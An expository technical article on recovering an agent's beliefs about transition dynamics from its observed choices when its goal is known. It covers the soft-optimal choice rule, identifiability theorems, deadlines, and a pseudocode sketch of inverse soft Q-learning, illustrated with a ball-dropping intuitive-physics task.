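# Inferring an agent's beliefs about dynamics from its behaviour when its goal is known

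## The problem: known goal, observed actions, unknown beliefs about what actions do

An agent can act sensibly towards a goal and still fail because it is wrong about what its actions do. To infer the agent's beliefs about dynamics, an observer who knows the goal watches the actions and looks for rules of cause and effect under which they would have been good choices. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience, economics and education have worked on versions of this problem.

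In the early 1980s, McCloskey, Washburn and Felch studied intuitive physics, or how untrained people understand motion and force, by asking people to walk in a straight line and drop a ball so that it would hit a target on the floor. A dropped ball keeps the forward speed of the hand that held it, so the walker has to let go before reaching the target. From a height of one metre, the ball falls for about 0.45 seconds, during which someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 63 centimetres. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* (Vicovaro, 2023) reports that about half of the participants let go directly above the target and missed. About half of the people given a similar question on paper predicted that the ball would fall straight down. *Intuitive Physics* (McCloskey, 1983) likened the thinking behind such errors to a theory of motion from the three centuries before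 Newton. The walkers who missed had the right goal, and letting go above the target would have worked if dropped objects lost their forward motion.

### The parts of a decision problem

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, a model of choice over time in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A simplified version of the ball task illustrates its parts. The walker is either one pace short of the target or directly above it, and in either place can release the ball or walk on. Walking on from one pace short leads to the spot above the target, and walking on from there counts as a miss. The task ends with a hit or a miss.

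A transition kernel is a table that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The real dynamics, P_real, describe what actually happens. Suppose that under P_real, a release one pace short of the target hits with probability 0.8 and a release above the target hits with probability 0.1. The internal model, P, is the table the walker acts as if it believed. For a walker who ignores inertia, suppose that P swaps these probabilities, giving 0.1 for a release one pace short and 0.8 for a release above the target.

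The reward r defines the goal numerically. Here it is 5 on the step that produces a hit and 0 on every other step. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, reduces a reward's value for each step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a certain hit one step later is worth 4.5 instead of 5. A policy π is the rule or set of probabilities the agent uses to pick an action in each state. One example is "always walk on until above the target, then release".

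The action value, or Q-value, is the total discounted reward the agent expects after taking an action in a state and choosing well from then on. It obeys the Bellman equation, which splits that total into the next reward and everything after it:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ], where V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) among the actions available in s.

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s) is the value of state s. For the ball task the two kernels give these Q-values:

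| Choice | Under the internal model P | Under the real dynamics P_real |
|---|---|---|
| One pace short: release | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| One pace short: walk on | 3.6 | 0.45 |
| Above the target: release | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Above the target: walk on | 0 | 0 |

The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state. Releasing one pace short has an advantage of 0.5 − 3.6 = −3.1 under P, so it looks like a bad mistake, but it is the best action under P_real. The walker who carries on expects 3.6 but gets 0.45 on average.

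### The soft-optimal choice rule

People and animals do not make the same choice every time they meet the same state. A theory on which the agent always takes the best action gives probability zero to any departure from it, so a single slip would rule out a kernel that explained everything else. Most work on the problem therefore uses a soft-optimal policy, under which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, a paper that treats the inference of beliefs about dynamics as a problem in its own right, write it as

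π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s. This formula has the name softmax. The Q-values in it satisfy the Bellman equation above with one change, which turns it into the soft Bellman equation: the value of a state is no longer the largest Q-value but

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a).

The log-sum is a smoothed maximum. It is close to the largest Q-value when that value is much larger than the others, and somewhat above it when several are similar. If two actions differ by 1 in Q-value, the agent takes the better one about 2.7 times as often as the other. Multiplying every reward by the same factor therefore makes the choices more deterministic or more random, and many authors control this with a separate scale parameter σ that divides the Q-values.

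In the ball task, a soft-optimal walker one pace short carries on with probability 0.96 if it has the false model, and releases with the same probability if it has the true one. Taking logarithms of the choice rule gives log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the soft advantage. How often the agent takes an action therefore measures how good the agent expects that action to be, and that expectation depends on P.

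Economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at this formula separately and interpret it differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both traditions. In the economic interpretation, small private influences called preference shocks alter the value of each action. At each moment the agent adds these shocks to the Q-values and takes the action with the largest total. The observer cannot see the shocks, so the choices look random. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values), the choice probabilities from the observer's perspective are exactly the softmax. In the machine-learning interpretation, the agent randomises because its objective includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. At each state it picks probabilities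 π to maximise Σ π(a) Q(a) − Σ π(a) log π(a). Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, makes Q(a) − log π(a) the same for every action. This also gives the softmax, and the maximum value of the objective is the log-sum.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two versions produce the same Q-values, policy and distribution of recorded behaviour when the shocks have mean zero and unit scale and the entropy bonus has weight one, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. Rawat and Rust doubt that a person would care about the entropy of a policy for its own sake, and the shock version does seem more natural for human subjects. The choice between the versions makes no difference to estimating P, but it does matter that both imply mistakes are rarer when they lose more value. If an agent's mistakes are unrelated to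 how much value they lose, as with a trembling hand, the formula is wrong for that agent and some of the resulting error will end up in the estimate of P.

### Planning, inverse reinforcement learning and the recovery of the model

Leaving the discount factor aside, the setting has a reward, a kernel and a policy, and any two of them can serve as the starting point in a search for the other. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, set out the possibilities this way:

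| Problem | Starting point | What it finds | In the ball task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | reward and kernel | policy | where to let go, given the target and the physics |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | policy and kernel | reward | what the walker was aiming at |
| Recovering the model | policy and reward | kernel | how the walker thinks balls fall |

Planning is a standard computation that solves the Bellman equation to find the best actions. Nearly all of the large literature on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator's transition kernel is the real one. When that assumption is false, the method makes predictable errors. For example, applied with Newtonian physics to the walkers who let go above the target, it would infer that they were aiming about a pace past it.

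The same example shows why the reward must be known independently if we want to infer the kernel. An agent that aims at the target and ignores inertia would make the same release as one that aims a pace beyond the target and understands inertia. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a collection of open problems for mathematicians, makes the general point that behaviour alone cannot determine both goal and model, even in principle, because many pairings of the two fit the same behaviour. Further assumptions can resolve the ambiguity, and the present problem assumes that the reward is known.

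"The kernel" in the last row of the table can mean either the real dynamics, P_real, or the agent's model of them. In the main theorem of Richens and colleagues, the procedure recovers an approximation of P_real from an agent that succeeds in the real world at a wide range of goals. They note that if the agent is instead assumed to do well according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is true. This second version is the relevant one for an agent that fails.

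### Why a record of transitions misses the belief

The standard way to learn a transition kernel from data estimates the real dynamics, not the agent's beliefs about them. One collects triples of state, action and next state, then counts how often each next state followed each state and action, or trains a regression model to predict the next state. If a hundred walkers release the ball above the target, about ten will hit and ninety will miss, so the estimated probability of a hit will be about 0.1, which is the entry in P_real. The estimate would be the same whether the walkers were all certain of hitting or were all physicists told to miss.

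The next state in each triple is the one that actually followed the agent's action. The data don't include the next state the agent expected, which often never occurred if the agent's belief was false. Reddy and colleagues start from this problem. On their account, an observer has a set of state and action pairs, which are only indirect evidence of the transitions the agent expected, because those expectations influenced its choice of actions.

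The informative moment in the ball task is when the walker passes the early release point still holding the ball, before anything goes wrong. Under the soft-optimal rule, the sequence "walk on, then release above the target" has probability 0.94 with the false model P and 0.026 with P_real. One such walk therefore favours the false model by a factor of about 36, without using where the ball landed. Estimation methods build on this comparison by searching for a kernel that makes the recorded actions likely.

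Transition records still supply the P_real against which to compare the recovered belief. They can stand in for the belief itself only if it matches P_real, an assumption economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust point out that "model-free" forms of inverse reinforcement learning implicitly make the same assumption, because they use recorded transitions directly without writing down a kernel.

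### Where the problem came from

The oldest strand is the economic literature on dynamic discrete choice, which models people repeatedly choosing among a few options. Rust (1987) extended McFadden's earlier theory of one-off choices to such sequences and supplied the softmax formula with its forward-looking Q-values. The stated aim was to recover both preferences and beliefs, but in practice researchers usually fixed the beliefs by assuming rational expectations and estimated only the preferences. Rawat and Rust say that researchers can instead fix the preferences and estimate the beliefs when the reward is beyond dispute. Their example is professional tennis, where the server's only reward is winning the game.

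In neuroscience, the question came from control engineering, where those inferring a controller's objective had generally assumed that the controller knew the system it was steering. Golub, Chase and Yu (2013), in *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, dropped this assumption for a monkey operating a brain-machine interface, a device that turns recorded neural activity into movement commands. The task goals were known. The internal model they estimated differed from the interface's real dynamics and explained the recorded neural signals significantly better. This is stronger evidence that the monkey had a false model than a poor task score would have been, because clumsiness alone would not explain why one particular false model fit better than the real dynamics.

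Reddy and colleagues then generalised the problem in 2018. The monkey study had relied on linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, and earlier work by Rafferty and co-workers on students' misconceptions had chosen from a fixed list of candidate beliefs. The 2018 method allows continuous states and non-linear dynamics. Reddy and colleagues tried it on twelve people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, and recovered a model in which the game ran slower than it really did. That fits the way the players crashed, as if they underestimated gravity. The study supports the approach more than it supports any detailed claim about what people believe, because the sample was small, with twelve players of one game, and the dynamics models for the continuous tasks had at most seven adjustable parameters.

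### What the observer has to assume

The inference rests on the following assumptions:

- The observer knows the reward. An experimenter can set it by instruction, as with the target on the floor, and the rules of a game can fix it. Reddy and colleagues remark that their method could in principle run without known rewards, but that in practice this usually makes the correct internal model too hard to learn.
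- The agent chooses near-optimally under its internal model. All systematic error then has to come from P, and only unsystematic error from the softmax. An agent that plans badly with a true model breaks this assumption, and its behaviour can look much like that of an agent that plans well with a false one.
- The belief stays fixed while the observer watches. Reddy and colleagues think this reasonable for someone who has practised with a system and still finds it unintuitive. It is less safe for a beginner, who may learn from every miss. Some false beliefs do seem to survive experience: Vicovaro reports that when people watched videos of an object falling from a moving carrier, about half still said that it fell straight down.
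- The internal model is the same across tasks. Only then can an observer pool demonstrations with different goals. Intuitive physics gives some reason for caution here, since *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* argues that people draw on different physical knowledge in different tasks. A model recovered from ball-dropping might not describe how the same person catches a ball.

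"Belief" here is shorthand for the model that guides action, which is whatever kernel makes the behaviour near-optimal. The agent need not hold this model as a table of probabilities in its head, and the model need not match what the person would say if asked. Reddy and colleagues allow that a person might know the real dynamics and still plan with a simpler version because the full one is too much work. The list also does not guarantee a single answer. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) proves that two different kernels can make the same actions optimal for every reward in a large class.

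## What choices reveal about the internal model, and what they leave open

Suppose a task has n states and m actions in each state. A soft-optimal agent's m choice probabilities in each state sum to one, so an observer who watches a single task indefinitely learns n(m − 1) independent numbers. The agent's internal model has n next-state probabilities for each of the nm state-action pairs. These also sum to one for each pair, so the model has nm(n − 1) independent numbers. With 10 states and 4 actions, the observer would have to work out 360 numbers from 30.

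Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine it uniquely. By this count, the internal model is not identifiable from one task unless the observer already knows most of it. More tasks help, but less than this count would lead one to expect. How much they help depends on the kind of reward, and on whether the observer sees only the agent's best actions or also how often it takes other actions.

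### What a single task can show

The logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities (the log-odds) equals the difference between the two Q-values. Rawat and Rust conclude that a policy gives differences in Q-value and never their level. If the reward depends only on the state and action, an observer who knows it can subtract it from the comparison:

log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] − [r(s, a) − r(s, b)] = γ Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, b)] V(s′).

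Comparing two actions yields one number, a weighted sum of the differences between two rows of the transition kernel. The weights are the values V(s′), which the observer cannot see and which depend on the kernel. Because these unknown values multiply the unknown transition probabilities, the average of two models that fit the behaviour may not fit it. Ghatrani describes the search for transition probabilities that make a given policy optimal as a nonconvex bilinear problem.

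The ball task from the previous section looks easier only because it assumes most of the table is known. If the walker is certain about the effects of walking, the only unknown entries are the two hit probabilities, which can be inferred from the two choice probabilities. Above the target, the log-odds of releasing are five times the believed chance of a hit, so a release rate of 98.2% implies a belief of 0.8. The rate of walking on from one pace short then gives the other belief, 0.1.

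The walker might also expect to fumble the ball on the extra pace. A walker who assigns a 10% chance to fumbling and a 2.8% chance to hitting on an early release makes each choice as often as one who assigns no chance to fumbling and a 10% chance to hitting on an early release. No amount of data from this task could distinguish the two explanations.

Reddy and colleagues point out an extreme version of the problem. If all the demonstrations come from one task, an observer can explain them with a model in which every action leads straight to the best possible next state, such as the target in a navigation task. Any behaviour would be optimal for an agent with this belief.

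Under the soft-optimal rule this model does not fit particularly well, because it implies that the agent takes every action equally often. It is easy to fix by having the actions the agent usually took lead to the target and the others lead away from it. The revised model fits the record of the single task closely, but it may be unrelated to what the agent believes. A second task with a different target constrains the model, because one action in one state cannot lead for certain to both targets. Practical methods therefore pool several tasks or add a prior that favours models close to the real dynamics.

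For a large class of rewards, no number of tasks is enough, even though 12 would be enough by the count alone in the example with 10 states and 4 actions (12 × 30 = 360).

### Models that agree on every best action

Batra considers an ideal observer who knows the agent's optimal actions in every state, for every reward in some class. Two transition kernels are behaviourally equivalent for that class if they lead to the same optimal actions in every state for each of those rewards. If this observer cannot tell two kernels apart, neither can someone who sees only a finite record of optimal actions for rewards in the class.

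The central result concerns rewards of the form r(s, a), which depend on the state and the action but not on what happens next. A wage or a cost of effort is of this kind. Write P_{s,a} for the row of next-state probabilities after action a in state s, and P′ for a second kernel. Batra proves that P and P′ are equivalent exactly when

P′_{s,a} = ( P_{s,a} + (1/γ) e_s (L − I) ) L⁻¹

for every state and action. Here I is the identity matrix, e_s(L − I) is row s of the matrix L − I, and L is an invertible n × n matrix whose rows each sum to one (L**1** = **1**, where **1** is the vector of ones). One matrix L has to serve for the whole kernel. The entries of P′ must also come out non-negative, since they are probabilities.

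The table illustrates the formula for two states and two actions, with γ = 0.8 and L having rows (1.1, −0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). The upper half gives the two kernels. The lower half applies them to a task in which action a gives a reward of 2.3 in state 0, action b gives 1.3 there, and neither action gives a reward in state 1.

| | Model P | Model P′ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of moving to state 0: from state 0, action a | 0.5 | 17/36 ≈ 0.47 |
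| Chance of moving to state 0: from state 0, action b | 0.7 | 25/36 ≈ 0.69 |
| Chance of moving to state 0: from state 1, action a | 0.4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of moving to state 0: from state 1, action b | 0.2 | 5/18 ≈ 0.28 |
| Value of state 0 | 6.5 | 6.75 |
| Value of state 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Advantage of b in state 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Advantage of b in state 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The two models differ on every transition and on the value of both states, yet action a is best in both states under either model, by the same margin. With any other rewards for the four state-action pairs, the two models would still give the same best action in each state, by the same margin.

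The reason is that two kinds of belief offset each other. Under P, switching from a to b in state 0 raises the chance of landing in state 0 by 0.2, and state 0 is worth 2.5 more than state 1. Under P′, the switch raises the chance by 0.222, but the gap in value is only 2.25. Multiplying the change in probability by the gap in value gives 0.5 in both cases. An agent that thinks its actions have more influence on the next state, but that the next state matters less, therefore behaves like an agent that believes the reverse. An observer who could read the values themselves would notice the difference. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, prove that numerical Q-values for as many goals as there are states almost always determine the whole kernel.

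#### Why the formula holds

In one direction the proof is short. Multiplying the formula on the right by L, and then by γ, gives γP′_{s,a}L = γP_{s,a} + e_s(L − I). It follows that for every vector v,

r(s, a) + γP′_{s,a}Lv − (Lv)(s) = r(s, a) + γP_{s,a}v − v(s).

If v lists the values of the states under P, the right-hand side is the advantage of action a, which is zero for the best actions and negative for the rest. The same must be true of the left-hand side, so Lv solves the Bellman equation under P′. In the table, multiplying L by (6.5, 4) does give (6.75, 4.5).

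The converse uses rewards that make the agent indifferent. For any v, the reward r(s, a) = v(s) − γP_{s,a}v offsets the expected future exactly, so that under P every action ties and the state values are v. If P′ has the same optimal actions, every action must tie under P′ as well, with some other values w. When all actions tie, every policy π is optimal, so for every π

(I − γP′^π) w = (I − γP^π) v,

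where P^π is the matrix of transitions that the agent expects when it follows π. Solving with one fixed policy gives w = Lv, with L = (I − γP′^π)⁻¹(I − γP^π). The same w has to satisfy the equation for all the other policies too, so the same L does. Reading the equation one row at a time then gives the formula.

The result does not depend on exact ties, which hardly ever occur in real data. Batra shows that rewards with a single best action in every state lead to the same family of kernels, because any reward with ties is a limit of rewards without them.

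An observer who sees only the agent's best actions can also learn magnitudes by finding where the agent is indifferent. In the task above, the observer could gradually raise the reward for b in state 0. The agent switches from a to b when the increase reaches 0.6, the size of b's disadvantage. If every reward is available, the observer can measure every advantage this way, and Batra proves that equivalent kernels agree on the advantages under every deterministic policy. These kernels can still differ in their transition probabilities.

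#### How large the family is

The matrix L has n² entries, and the requirement that its rows sum to one removes n degrees of freedom. If no transition probability in P is zero, small changes to L keep all the probabilities positive, and different matrices give different kernels. The kernels equivalent to P then form a family of dimension n(n − 1) around it. The full space of kernels has dimension mn(n − 1), so 1/m of the dimensions remain undetermined. With 10 states and 4 actions, the observer can never determine 90 of the 360 dimensions. Having more actions reduces this share, because each extra action adds comparisons that an equivalent kernel has to preserve.

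The calculation requires strictly positive probabilities. In a maze where each action leads to one square with certainty, most choices of L would produce negative probabilities, so the family may be much smaller. An observer who is sure which transitions the agent regards as impossible can exclude many alternatives.

Part of the family has a simple interpretation. If every row of L − I is the same vector d, the formula reduces to

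P′_{s,a} = P_{s,a} + ((1 − γ)/γ) d.

The same shift then applies to every row of the kernel. For example, raising all four chances of moving to state 0 in model P by 0.1 would give 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. In the task above, this adds 1 to the value of both states without changing any choice. An agent that is equally optimistic about every action in every state has no reason to act differently from a less optimistic one. Its choices under rewards of this kind therefore cannot reveal this optimism, although it would be a substantial error about the world.

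### Rewards for outcomes and rewards for states

The observer can do much better if the reward may also depend on the next state, as in r(s, a, s′). Such a reward can work as a bet on the result of one action. In state 1, action a leads to state 0 with probability 0.4 under model P and 0.5 under model P′. Suppose the agent, when it takes a in state 1, gains 6 if it lands in state 0 and loses 4 if it lands in state 1, and gets nothing for anything else. The bet's expected reward is 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0 under P, which leaves the agent indifferent, and 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 under P′, so the agent takes it.

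If two kernels differ in a row, the observer can construct a bet whose expected value is zero under one and positive under the other. The agent must have another action in that state to be able to decline the bet. Batra uses this argument to prove that rewards of the form r(s, a, s′) determine every row in states with at least two actions.

The row for a state with only one action can stay hidden if rewarding visits to that state never changes any optimal action. In Batra's example, state 0 has two actions that both lead to either state with probability ½, and state 1 has a single action. The agent's choices cannot reveal whether that single action leads to state 0 for certain or only half the time, whatever the reward, because the agent cannot influence how often it visits state 1. If at least one state offers a real choice, a randomly chosen kernel without zeros has probability zero of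 being such a case.

Most goals do not include bets of this kind. When the goal is to reach a target on the floor or a landing site, the agent earns reward for being in a certain state, however it got there, so the reward has the form r(s). Giving the reward on arrival instead of one step later does not change the best actions, because it only rescales the total and removes a term that the agent cannot affect.

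An observer learns the least from state rewards when it sees only best actions. Under a given kernel, each deterministic policy is optimal for some set of state rewards. Batra proves that two kernels are equivalent for this class exactly when every deterministic policy has the same set under both. Linear inequalities describe each set and there are finitely many policies, so one can test any given pair of kernels. For rewards of the form r(s, a), there is a formula for all the kernels equivalent to a given one, but nobody has yet found such a formula for state rewards.

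Another of Batra's examples shows how much can remain open. It has two states and two actions, and here are the chances of moving to state 1 under two models, labelled A and B:

| Chance of moving to state 1 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| From state 0, action a | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| From state 0, action b | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| From state 1, action a | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| From state 1, action b | 0.5 | 0.5 |

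Under both models, b is more likely than a to lead to state 1 from either state. The agent should therefore always take b if state 1 has the higher reward, and always take a if state 0 does. Every kernel with this property gives the same best actions for every state reward, so the observer learns only which action is more likely to lead to state 1 from each state, not any of the four probabilities. No matrix L connects models A and B, so rewards for individual actions would distinguish them.

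### What choice frequencies add

Under the soft-optimal rule, the observer can also learn from how often the agent takes the other actions. Batra's paper covers only optimal actions, but the results below on soft-optimal choice follow from its central identity in a few steps.

Models A and B are a good place to start. With a state reward, the immediate payment is the same for both actions, so the log-odds of b over a in state s are

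γ [P(1 | s, b) − P(1 | s, a)] · [V(1) − V(0)].

Dividing the log-odds in state 0 by the log-odds in state 1 cancels the discount factor and the gap in value, which are the same in both states. The ratio is 0.4/0.2 = 2 under model A and 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 under model B, for any reward that distinguishes the two states. The scale parameter σ would cancel too, so the observer does not need to know how noisy the agent is.

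Suppose an agent takes b in state 1 about 62% of the time (log-odds of 0.5). It should then take b in state 0 about 73% of the time under model A and about 54% under model B. About a hundred choices in each state would usually be enough to tell which model it has. The agent's best actions alone could never distinguish the two models, even if we observed them under every state reward.

#### What the frequencies still cannot separate

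The same does not hold for two kernels that a matrix L connects. The identity in Batra's proof holds for every vector v, including the soft values V of the states under P. With v = V, the right-hand side, r(s, a) + γP_{s,a}V − V(s), is the soft advantage, which equals log π(a | s), so the left-hand side equals log π(a | s) too. Since the probabilities in each state sum to one, LV satisfies the soft Bellman equation under P′, and that equation has only one solution. The soft-optimal policy under P′ is therefore also π, and every choice frequency is identical, for every reward of the form r(s, a) and at any noise level. In the example with γ = 0.8, no amount of such data would be enough to tell whether the agent believes P or P′.

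Graded choices do get the observer to this limit with few tasks. Take n − 1 tasks in which the soft values, together with the constant vector **1**, are linearly independent. Suppose that two kernels P and P′ give the same choice probabilities in all of these tasks, and let V_k and V′_k be the soft values in task k under the two kernels. There is exactly one matrix L that turns each V_k into V′_k and leaves **1** unchanged. Equal choice probabilities mean equal soft advantages, so

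γP′_{s,a}LV_k − (LV_k)(s) = γP_{s,a}V_k − V_k(s)

for every task k. The equation also holds with **1** in place of V_k, because the rows of both kernels sum to one. Two linear expressions that agree on n independent vectors agree on all vectors, and this gives Batra's formula. (L has to be invertible because I − γP^π is.)

With 10 states and 4 actions, nine suitable tasks are therefore enough to reach the 90-dimensional family, and further tasks with a reward of the form r(s, a) add nothing in principle. This matches the parameter count, since nine tasks give 9 × 30 = 270 numbers, which is 360 − 90. With two states, one task is enough if the states have different values.

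The nine tasks can all be ordinary tasks that reward states. For any set of values V, the state reward r(s) = V(s) − log Σ exp(γP_{s,a}V), where the sum runs over the actions, makes V the soft values. State rewards can therefore produce the same range of values as rewards for individual actions, so for a soft-optimal agent, target tasks are as informative about the kernel as any tasks that reward particular actions. Learning more about the kernel still requires rewards that depend on the outcome of a particular action.

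#### The price of using frequencies

This extra information depends on the softmax formula. Batra's theorems assume only that the agent takes optimal actions, and they would still hold for an agent that made occasional errors in any pattern, if the observer could set those errors aside. The ratio of log-odds is meaningful only if the probability of an error depends on how much value it loses, as the formula specifies. An agent might instead take the best action nine times out of ten in every state, however much value an error would lose. Its log-odds would be the same in both states, so the ratio would be 1, and an observer using the softmax formula would conclude that b has the same influence on the next state from both places, only because the formula misdescribes the agent's errors.

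Choice frequencies also give an imprecise estimate of a Q-value difference when the difference is large, because the agent then seldom takes the worse action. In the ball task, a walker with the false model fails to release the ball above the target less than 2% of the time, so a record of 100 such decisions would contain about two failures. The believed chance of a hit is one fifth of the log-odds of releasing. If the true belief were 0.8, the estimate from so few failures would have a standard error of about 0.15. The observer could be confident that the walker expects to hit from there, but could not tell whether the walker thinks the chance is 70% or 90%.

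The nine-task result has the same difficulty because it assumes exact frequencies. If several tasks give nearly the same values to the states, small errors in the frequencies become large errors in the inferred kernel. These errors should be smaller when the tasks' goals are in different parts of the environment than when they are close together.

### Deadlines

A deadline gives the observer another way to vary the task without changing the reward. As the deadline approaches, the agent has fewer steps left to plan for, so the values of the states change and so do its choices, while its beliefs about transitions may stay the same. Each step before the deadline is therefore a little like a separate task.

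An, Hu and Xiao (2018) show in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations* when people's repeated choices can reveal their beliefs, even if those beliefs are inaccurate. They assume that the beliefs do not change over time, that the discount factor is known, and that random influences on choice follow a known distribution, such as the one behind the softmax. They do not assume that the reward is known. With n states, 2n consecutive periods of choice frequencies can determine the beliefs, or 2n − 2 periods if they include the final one, as long as the choices vary enough from period to period.

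Their result also requires the observer to already know one row of the agent's beliefs. An and colleagues explain that the equations linking choices to beliefs contain only differences between rows, so different guesses about the missing row fit equally well. This is the uniform optimism described above. Shifting all the rows by the same amount leaves the differences between them unchanged, and a deadline does not reveal the shift.

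A deadline can help resolve the other kind of ambiguity, in which an agent overestimates its influence over where it ends up but sees less difference in value between the possible destinations, so the two effects offset each other in its choices. At the last step, beliefs about dynamics no longer matter, and the reward alone sets the values. One step earlier, no smaller difference in value offsets the overestimate, so an observer who knows the reward can detect it in the agent's choices.

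The missing row has to come from another source. An and colleagues suggest that people may have accurate beliefs in some extreme states, and they cite a survey in which respondents' expectations of survival matched the actuarial figures at age 68. They apply their approach to American household data on women's decisions to work and find that women in low-income households were too optimistic about the chance of their income rising. The direction of such a finding is informative, but its size depends on the beliefs the researchers took as known.

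Without a deadline, choice frequencies are the same in every period and this source of variation disappears. An and colleagues then need much stronger conditions. The observer must know all the agent's beliefs about one of the actions, and there must be an additional variable that affects the reward linearly and whose movements the agent predicts correctly. This could be an outside economic variable that, like a change of task, changes the stakes without changing the beliefs of interest.

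### What the theorems do not cover

Batra's observer knows the best actions for every reward in a class, but a real observer has only a handful of tasks. The best actions in a single task yield only inequalities. In the example with γ = 0.8, an observer who sees the agent take a in state 0 learns that b is worse there, but not that it is worse by 0.6. The region of kernels that satisfy the inequalities is larger than the family that L generates. Batra lists as an open question how quickly a finite set of tasks, perhaps chosen one at a time based on earlier answers, would shrink this region. The n − 1 tasks above determine the kernel only for an observer who has exact choice frequencies in every state.

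Records of behaviour usually lack some states, because an agent that follows a sensible route from start to goal never visits most of the environment. The observer therefore has no choices in those states to compare. Beliefs about an unvisited state can still affect behaviour elsewhere, but only through the value the agent places on reaching it. If someone avoids a path because they wrongly think it is dangerous, their avoidance shows that they expect little from the path, but not which danger they expect or what they think they could do about it. This gap makes false beliefs especially hard to study, since a false belief is often the reason for staying away.

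Agents may also be roughly optimal without following the softmax formula. In *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2024) develop a looser rule for experts such as doctors, who may regard several treatments as about equally good and use any of them. They count an action as acceptable if its Q-value is within a margin ε of the best. In each state, the Q-values of the actions the expert takes must then be within ε of each other and at least ε above the Q-value of any action the expert does not take. Benac and colleagues want to learn the real dynamics from competent experts, but the same inequalities would apply to the internal model of an agent that is near-optimal under its own beliefs.

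Infinitely many models satisfy these inequalities. Benac and colleagues give one method that picks a single estimate and another that estimates a probability distribution over models, which shows how much remains uncertain. Near-optimal behaviour can still rule out most of the models that the recorded transitions alone would allow. When the researchers drew candidate models from a distribution based only on those transitions, nearly all of them violated the inequalities.

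The method can exclude the agent's true model when a state has only a few recorded visits. If a state appears in the record, the method assumes that the agent rejected every action not recorded there. This is reasonable after many visits, but after two or three, an acceptable action may be missing by chance. If a state never appears, the method assumes that the agent would do whatever is best there under the candidate model, so the state places no direct restriction on its own transition probabilities.

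## Estimating the internal model from demonstrations

An observer with a finite record of actions can look for the internal model P that makes the record most probable. Under the soft-optimal rule, that probability is the product of exp[Q(s, a) − V(s)] over the recorded decisions. P affects this product only through the Q-values, which must solve the soft Bellman equation under P, and that equation rarely has a closed-form solution. Estimation methods differ mainly in how they handle this dependence.

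### Inverse soft Q-learning

Reddy and colleagues call their method inverse soft Q-learning. It has two kinds of unknowns. Each training task i has its own Q-function Q_i, because a new reward changes what every state is worth. All tasks share one internal model P, because the agent's beliefs about its actions do not depend on its goal. The method chooses the Q-functions and the model together so as to

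minimise Σ_i Σ_{(s, a) in D_i} − log π_i(a | s), subject to δ_i(s, a) = 0 for every task, state and action.

D_i is the set of demonstrations for task i, and π_i is the soft-optimal policy for Q_i. The quantity δ_i is the soft Bellman error, which is the gap between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation:

δ_i(s, a) = Q_i(s, a) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r_i(s, a, s′) + γ V_i(s′) ].

The objective fits the Q-functions to the agent's choices. The constraint ensures that an agent with internal model P and the known reward would have those Q-values.

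Thousands of exact constraints are awkward for gradient-based optimisers, so Reddy and colleagues use the penalty method. They drop the constraints and add the squared errors to the cost, with a fixed weight ρ:

cost = Σ_i Σ_{(s, a) in D_i} − log π_i(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ_i Σ_{s, a} δ_i(s, a)².

In pseudocode:

```
given: rewards r_1..r_n, demonstrations D_1..D_n, discount γ, weight ρ
start with a shared internal model P and a Q-function Q_i for each task

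for each task i:
    C_i = all state-action pairs                  (few, discrete states)
          or pairs that a random policy visits    (continuous states)

repeat until the cost settles:
    cost = 0
    for each task i, with V_i(s) = log Σ_a exp Q_i(s, a):
        for each (s, a) in D_i:
            cost = cost − [Q_i(s, a) − V_i(s)]
        for each (s, a) in C_i:
            target = Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) [r_i(s, a, s') + γ V_i(s')]
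            cost = cost + (ρ/2) [Q_i(s, a) − target]²
    change all Q_i and P by one gradient step that lowers the cost

return P
```

The inputs do not include the next states that actually followed the agent's actions. P appears only in the computation of the target, so the demonstrations influence it only through the Q-functions. Suppose the agent often takes an action that has a low value under the current P. The first term of the cost raises that action's Q-value, creating a gap between it and its target. Later gradient steps close the gap partly by moving probability in P towards next states that are valuable in that task. Because the tasks share P, this also changes the targets in every other task, so the optimiser has to balance the improvement in one task against the damage in the others.

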